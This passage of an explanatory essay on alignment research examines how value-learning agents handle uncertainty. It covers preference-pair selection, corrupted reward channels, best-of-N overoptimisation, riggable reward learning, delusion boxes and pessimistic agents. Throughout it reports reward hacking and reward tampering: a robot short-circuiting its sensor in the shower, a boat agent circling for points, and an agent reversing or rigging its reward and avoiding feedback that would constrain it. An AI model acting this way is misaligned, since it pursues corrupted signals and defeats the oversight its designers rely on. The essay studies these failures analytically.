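For the chatbot, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that the chatbot is trained on the same comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a good reply paired with a clearly worse one gives a less noisy training signal than two similar replies. Noise in people's answers is a less likely reason, because the rule measured uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble, which should shrink with more data even if the answers are as random as coin tosses. For the reward model, Melikidze and colleagues considered the difference between random and uncertain pairs too small to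 be significant.

### The case for asking about near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take the opposite view, that pairs with nearly equal rewards are the most informative. Their goal is to predict the preferred option correctly for every pair. If the estimated difference in reward between two replies is 2, give or take 1.5, it is already clear which is better. An estimate of 0.1, give or take 0.3, is more precise but leaves the better reply uncertain. They therefore judge the uncertainty of each pair relative to the size of the difference, and report better results than existing methods on real preference data.

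Both views can be right because the goals differ. A robot that has to pick one good trip loses little by confusing two that are almost equally good. A reward model that has to rank every pair correctly can't ignore them, but the ranking is expensive. If the system could learn about a pair only by asking about that pair, it would need about 20 answers to be reasonably sure of the order when the rewards differ by 1, and about 1,600 when they differ by 0.1. (In practice, answers about similar pairs help too.)

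If two options are exactly tied, no number of answers is enough to establish an order. Zhao and Jun exclude this case by assuming that every pair differs in reward. Without that assumption, a system that kept asking until it knew the order would ask question B forever.

### Slips, fatigue, ambivalence and disagreement

The logistic model treats every unexpected answer as random, but people give such answers for different reasons. They may press the wrong button, be tired, be torn between the options, or disagree with the other respondents.

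A slip reveals nothing about what someone wants, but it can badly mislead a system that does not allow for slips. Suppose one hypothesis puts the first option ahead by 10 and another puts it behind by 10. Under the logistic model, a single answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the system assumes that people press the wrong button 5% of the time, the same answer shifts the odds by a factor of at most 19, and a few more answers can correct the mistake.

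Fatigue makes slips more common as a session goes on. If the delivery robot's owner becomes so tired that only 75% of answers to question A match their preference, the information gain falls from 0.71 bits to 0.19. The robot would learn more by waiting until the next day.

Ambivalence is different because it may reflect what the person values. Someone might be torn between a kind reply and a frank one, and want the chatbot to ask which they need that day. If forced to choose, they would answer at random. Bıyık and colleagues offered an "About Equal" button in some of their simulations, which reduced wrong answers. It also helped volume removal, because a question with identical options no longer got the highest possible score. But the same "About Equal" answer can come from someone who doesn't care or from someone who cares about both options and can't choose. In the set-up that Liang and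 colleagues describe, a teacher can call two clips incomparable, but the system then discards the question, along with the information that the teacher found them incomparable.

Disagreement between people can look like chance. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want brief replies and half want detailed ones, and each user's answer matches their preference 95% of the time. If the system pools the answers, each one has an entropy of 1 bit, and collecting more answers will not reduce it. If the system knows which group a user belongs to, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits came from not knowing the user's group. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that when uncertainty seems irreducible, measuring more about each case may help more than collecting more labels.

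Even a clear majority can have more than one explanation. If 60% of answers favour brief replies, everyone may have the same slight preference, or two groups may have strong and opposite ones. A single reward model represents both cases as a reward difference of about 0.4. Asking the same people some of the questions again, after they have forgotten their first answers, would distinguish the two cases. People with a slight preference would repeat their answer about 52% of the time, and people with a strong one about 90%.

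When Zhou and Biyik trained on answers from crowd workers instead of simulated answers, none of the methods they tested predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, and note that their own method is designed to learn from one person.

Some systems filter out or mark down uncertain cases. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that uses the reward model's uncertainty to remove unreliable training examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several people's ratings of each action, treats a wide spread as a sign that the goal is ambiguous, and lowers the agent's confidence in that action. This is reasonable if the action would be hard to undo. But with the two groups of chatbot users, it would mark down both brief and detailed replies. It would be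 better to find out which kind each user wants.

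## Does seeking uncertainty lead value learners to unreliable regions?

A value learner that is attracted to uncertainty might do worse than ask useless questions. It might seek out the situations in which it is least able to tell good from bad. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent favours states whose value it is unsure of.
2. In some states it can't remove that uncertainty, because the feedback there is random, contradictory, corrupted or outside anything its model can represent.
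3. Strong optimisation finds such states.

The agent will therefore tend to go where its value estimates deserve the least trust, and it may stay there.

This resembles the noisy-TV problem, with feedback about value in place of the picture on the screen. But each premise holds only for some agents, and an agent may be attracted to uncertainty that it can remove. Recent alignment writing seems to rarely make this comparison, so most of the evidence comes from work on related problems.

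### Which value learners favour uncertainty

An agent can learn values without seeking uncertainty. It can choose whatever has the highest expected value under its current beliefs, and ask a question only when the answer is useful enough to justify asking. The first premise is true of optimistic agents and agents with a bonus for disagreement about the reward, such as the one Liang and colleagues built.

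Designers have good reasons to build such agents. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind algorithm that trains language models on human preferences with far less data than usual. They credit the gain partly to a network that models uncertainty about the reward and to information-directed exploration. A poor choice there presumably wastes little more than one comparison, but it may have much worse consequences for a robot that has to act before people can judge the result.

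### Corruption is different from noise

Random feedback averages out, so the agent can learn a state's value well even though it can't predict the next rating. Contradictory ratings from two groups of people also average out, but the average may suit neither group.

Corrupted feedback is wrong on average, so more of it doesn't help. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which makes the sensor always show the maximum. They also cite a real agent that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

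The robot stays in the shower because the reward looks high. Neither agent is looking for uncertainty, and a bonus for surprise or disagreement would soon fade in the shower because the readings there are perfectly consistent.

If the robot knows that its readings may be false, its uncertainty can become permanent, and it may never learn whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can do well in every case if every form of corruption is possible. Suppose the true reward of each state $s$ is $R(s)$, between 0 and 1. There is then a second world in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and a different corruption produces exactly the same readings. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

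The agent can still fail under milder assumptions. Suppose at most two states are corrupt, most states are rewarding, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward will explore, then settle in the state that seems best. But the same readings also fit a world in which that state is the worst. With $n$ possibly corrupt states, the agent can lose as much as $1 - 1/n$ of the maximum reward at each step, or 99% when $n = 100$. This is a worst case, and the agent might reasonably have thought it improbable. Again, the agent chose the state because it looked good, not because its value was uncertain.

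An agent can learn more about a state's true reward if it also gets feedback about that state elsewhere. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. If it can also get feedback about the shower in other places, for example from a person's careful evaluation, it can compare the reports. Everitt and colleagues show that if feedback is false in at most $q$ places, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote from more than $2q$ places (five are enough when $q = 2$), or from a single place that it knows to be safe. Whether corruption leaves irreducible uncertainty therefore depends on where else the agent can get feedback about the state.

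### What strong optimisation finds

An agent can end up favouring uncertain options even when exploration is not its goal. Reward models contain errors that vary by chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained independently with identical settings gave different scores.

In a simple example, an agent compares 100 familiar options with 100 unfamiliar ones, all worth 0. Its estimates are typically off by 0.1 for the familiar options and by 1 for the unfamiliar ones, so the best familiar option will seem to be worth about 0.25 and the best unfamiliar one about 2.5. The agent picks the unfamiliar option because its estimates for unfamiliar options are less reliable. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior would avoid this by pulling its less reliable estimates further towards the average, but a system that uses a reward model's scores without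 this adjustment would not.

Searching more options makes the error larger. If estimates are typically off by 1, the highest estimate among 10 worthless options will be about 1.5, and among 1,000 about 3.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies this kind of failure in *best-of-N sampling*, where a language model writes $N$ replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The quality of the chosen reply can fall as $N$ increases.

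The third premise is therefore well supported for errors that make a state look better than it is. Errors that make a state look worse only lead the agent to overlook it. Weaker optimisation reduces the danger. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent can be safer if it chooses at random among the states that look good enough, provided that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If 100 states qualify and two are corrupt, the agent has a 2% chance of picking a corrupt one, while an agent that always picks the best-looking state may pick a corrupt one every time.

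### Uncertainty that no answer can settle

The main reply to the argument is that an agent has no reason to pursue uncertainty that it can't remove. The *value of information* measures how much an answer $y$ would improve the agent's decision:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

where $U(a)$ is the worth of option $a$. Say a robot can do job A, which it knows is worth 0.6, or job B, which is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before choosing, it can ask someone whether B is worth doing:

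| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected worth of the robot's choice | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0 |

If the answers are coin tosses, the robot never finds out what B is worth, but it does job A instead of continuing to ask. A Bayesian agent that has the right model and maximises expected value is therefore safe from this kind of capture. An upper-confidence agent with the right noise level also eventually stops favouring noisy payouts.

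An optimist can still get stuck if the feedback contains no information about the value. Suppose the robot knows that the answers about B are coin tosses. Its beliefs about B never change, so it never rules out that B is worth 1. A robot that values each job at the most it could plausibly be worth will do B forever, although B is worth only 0.5 on average. The optimistic agent that Parisi and colleagues described had the same problem and kept returning to a small coin whose reward it never saw.

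The whole argument holds in this case. Better inference wouldn't help, because the robot's beliefs are already correct. The mistake is to be optimistic about something it can't learn.

### Mistaking noise for something learnable

Real value learners only approximate Bayesian reasoning, and an ensemble of reward models can keep disagreeing about noise. Human feedback is also scarce. A television can show an agent thousands of frames in minutes, but a person might answer only a few dozen questions, so disagreement that should fade in theory may last for the whole project.

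A wrong model can make noise look permanently informative. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase "camping on a toy" for an agent that keeps collecting information about something that keeps changing, such as the latest throw of a die. A value learner could do the same with a person's moods. Suppose the delivery robot believes that its owner wakes up each day wanting either fast or smooth trips, with equal probability, and that the owner reports this preference correctly 95% of the time. Each day's answer then seems to provide 0.71 bits. If the owner is answering at random, the robot still counts 0.71 bits a day. Contradictory answers never make it doubt its model because it expects the owner's preference to change.

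The robot could test whether the answers are random by repeating the question on the same day, because random answers would agree only half the time. A robot whose model doesn't allow for random answers has no reason to run this test.

### Feedback the agent can randomise

A value learner can also create noise itself, like an agent holding the TV's remote control. A robot with a bonus for unpredictable answers could wait until its owner was tired before asking them questions. It might also make its own goal depend on chance.

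*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it will be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half the games it tried to win, reversing the reward raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

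White and black each still have probability 1/2 of being the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *unriggable*, because the agent can't push the expected outcome of learning in either direction. They show that this isn't enough. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent can discover the reward but not alter it.

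The chess agent exploits the coin because doing so makes its goal easier to achieve. A bonus for learning about the reward would give it another reason to toss the coin. If each toss could reset the agent's goal, each would provide 1 bit of information about what to pursue, and the agent could keep tossing forever. With an uninfluenceable learning process, the tosses would provide no information about its goal. A bonus that counts only information about lasting facts protects an explorer in the same way.

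Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid, where the agent plays a child choosing a career. Money is worth 10 if the right career is banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is doctor. Each move costs 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career that whichever parent it asks first recommends, and if it asks neither, it gives each career equal weight. A *counterfactual* agent instead pursues what the mother would have said if the agent had simply gone to her. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as the correct one:

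| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it counts | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the agent knows | Asks the mother anyway | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor, and the agent knows | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

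In the second case, the standard agent stays uncertain on purpose because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. It has no bonus for uncertainty, but it benefits from staying uncertain because its goal depends on what it has asked.

The counterfactual remedy requires the designer to specify in advance what would count as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to rig it.

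### A box that rewrites observations

An agent might gain control over everything it observes, including its feedback. Ring and Orseau call a device that allows this a *delusion box* in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), and ask which ideal agents would use it. An agent that seeks reward sets the reading to its maximum. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar{r}$, it does so at the latest when the probability it gives to having such a box exceeds

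$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}},$$

which is 2/3 for an average reward of 0.5. An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box show something easy to predict, which blinds it to the world.

The exception is the *knowledge-seeking agent*, which Orseau designed to explore its world without a teacher (*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, 2011). It looks for observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. It can already predict the output of a program it wrote for the box, so it learns more by looking outside.

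This suggests that seeking uncertainty could protect an agent from false feedback. However, Ring and Orseau treat every possible environment as a deterministic program. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that their argument relies on the box being unable to produce random observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that their arguments are not complete proofs.

If the box contained a random number generator, it would work like a noisy television with a remote control. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories it considered improbable, and each random picture from a set of eight makes its history eight times less probable, however many pictures it has already seen. In Aslanides' maze, the Square agent, whose reward is closely related, stayed at the noisy tile. The later knowledge-seeking agent by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter pursues information gain, so it would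 not have this reason to stay with the box.

### Wasted effort, wrong estimates and irreversible harm

The noisy-TV experiments directly support only the claim that uncertainty-seeking agents can waste their time. People who warn about these agents often conflate this outcome with two others: acting on a wrong estimate of value and doing irreversible harm while exploring.

An agent that moves back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge is wasting effort, but it correctly expects to keep getting a bonus for crossing the boundary. Such waste can lead to wrong estimates later, because an agent that spends its time on noise learns little about anything else, as happened in the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic*. Similarly, a value learner that asked only about ties would know little about the choices that mattered.

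The boat in the lagoon is better evidence for the second outcome. It scored high but performed poorly, and the gap can be explained without an exploration bonus. The noisy-TV experiments can't show this kind of error because the agent in them isn't learning what people value. They show a preference for unpredictable observations, which an agent can have even when its value estimates are accurate.

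*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines irreversible harm to agents that eventually do as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. To keep this guarantee, an agent has to try everything over and over, because one more attempt might lead to the maximum reward forever. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something with a fixed chance of destroying it, it will eventually be destroyed. With a 1% risk each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%. It can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to do such things, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

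This proof does not depend on noise. It applies to several agents, including Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". Inq explores more when it expects to gain more information, so it does not keep exploring randomness it already understands. Solving the noisy-TV problem can therefore leave an agent just as reckless.

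The result assumes that the environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever, and it applies only over unlimited time, to agents with a guarantee that no practical system has. An ideal Bayesian agent that weighs exploration against the reward it gives up may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, or else never gives anything. Trying the second button once at the start raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, so the agent sensibly never presses it again, even though the button might have started giving rewards a moment later.

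The alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues comes closest to connecting noise with an irreversible outcome, because an agent that chooses the random display permanently gives up the chance to inspect. But the agent loses only information, and nothing in the machine is dangerous.

### What pessimism buys and what it costs

An agent can treat uncertainty as a reason to stay away. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that collects the most probable models of its world until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

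If B in the two-job example instead has a 90% chance of being worth 1, its average worth is 0.9, well above A's 0.6. At $\beta = 0.95$, the agent has to include the model in which B is worth 0, so it chooses A. At $\beta = 0.8$, the favourable model is enough by itself, so the agent chooses B. A pessimistic agent can therefore ignore a 10% chance of failure if its $\beta$ is too low.

With a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even one that its designers could not define. The reason is that its possible worlds include one that matches the true world until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. As long as the agent takes this model into account, causing the event looks worthless. If the model's prior probability is $m$, then

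$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause the event}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{m}.$$

If $m$ is one in a million, limiting this risk to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter note that these figures would improve if a trusted mentor chose the actions for a long initial period, because the true world would then start with a higher probability.

The agent also needs the mentor afterwards, since pessimism discourages it from exploring. It hands over control when it thinks the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. Its behavior can differ from the mentor's. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose that one more often.

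These guarantees require the true world to be among the agent's models. The calculation is intractable except with very simple models, and the performance results hold only in the limit. The protection also covers events that people would welcome, so the agent will probably leave any particular breakthrough to its mentor. Pessimism also works only where the agent is uncertain. If the reward in the shower is real according to all its models, even its worst-case estimate will be high.

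Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, which also leaves exploration to a mentor but defers to the mentor more often when the expected information gain is higher. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, as long as it is unlikely to wander into one. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

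Whether optimism or pessimism suits a system depends on whether it learns from its choices. In best-of-N sampling, the system usually learns nothing from the reply it picks, so trying an uncertain one has no benefit. Yu and colleagues use pessimism there to reduce the damage from reward-model errors. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm keeps learning from people's choices, so exploring can be useful. A chatbot could reasonably do both, showing uncertain replies to people who are paid to compare them and avoiding those replies when someone is about to act on its advice.
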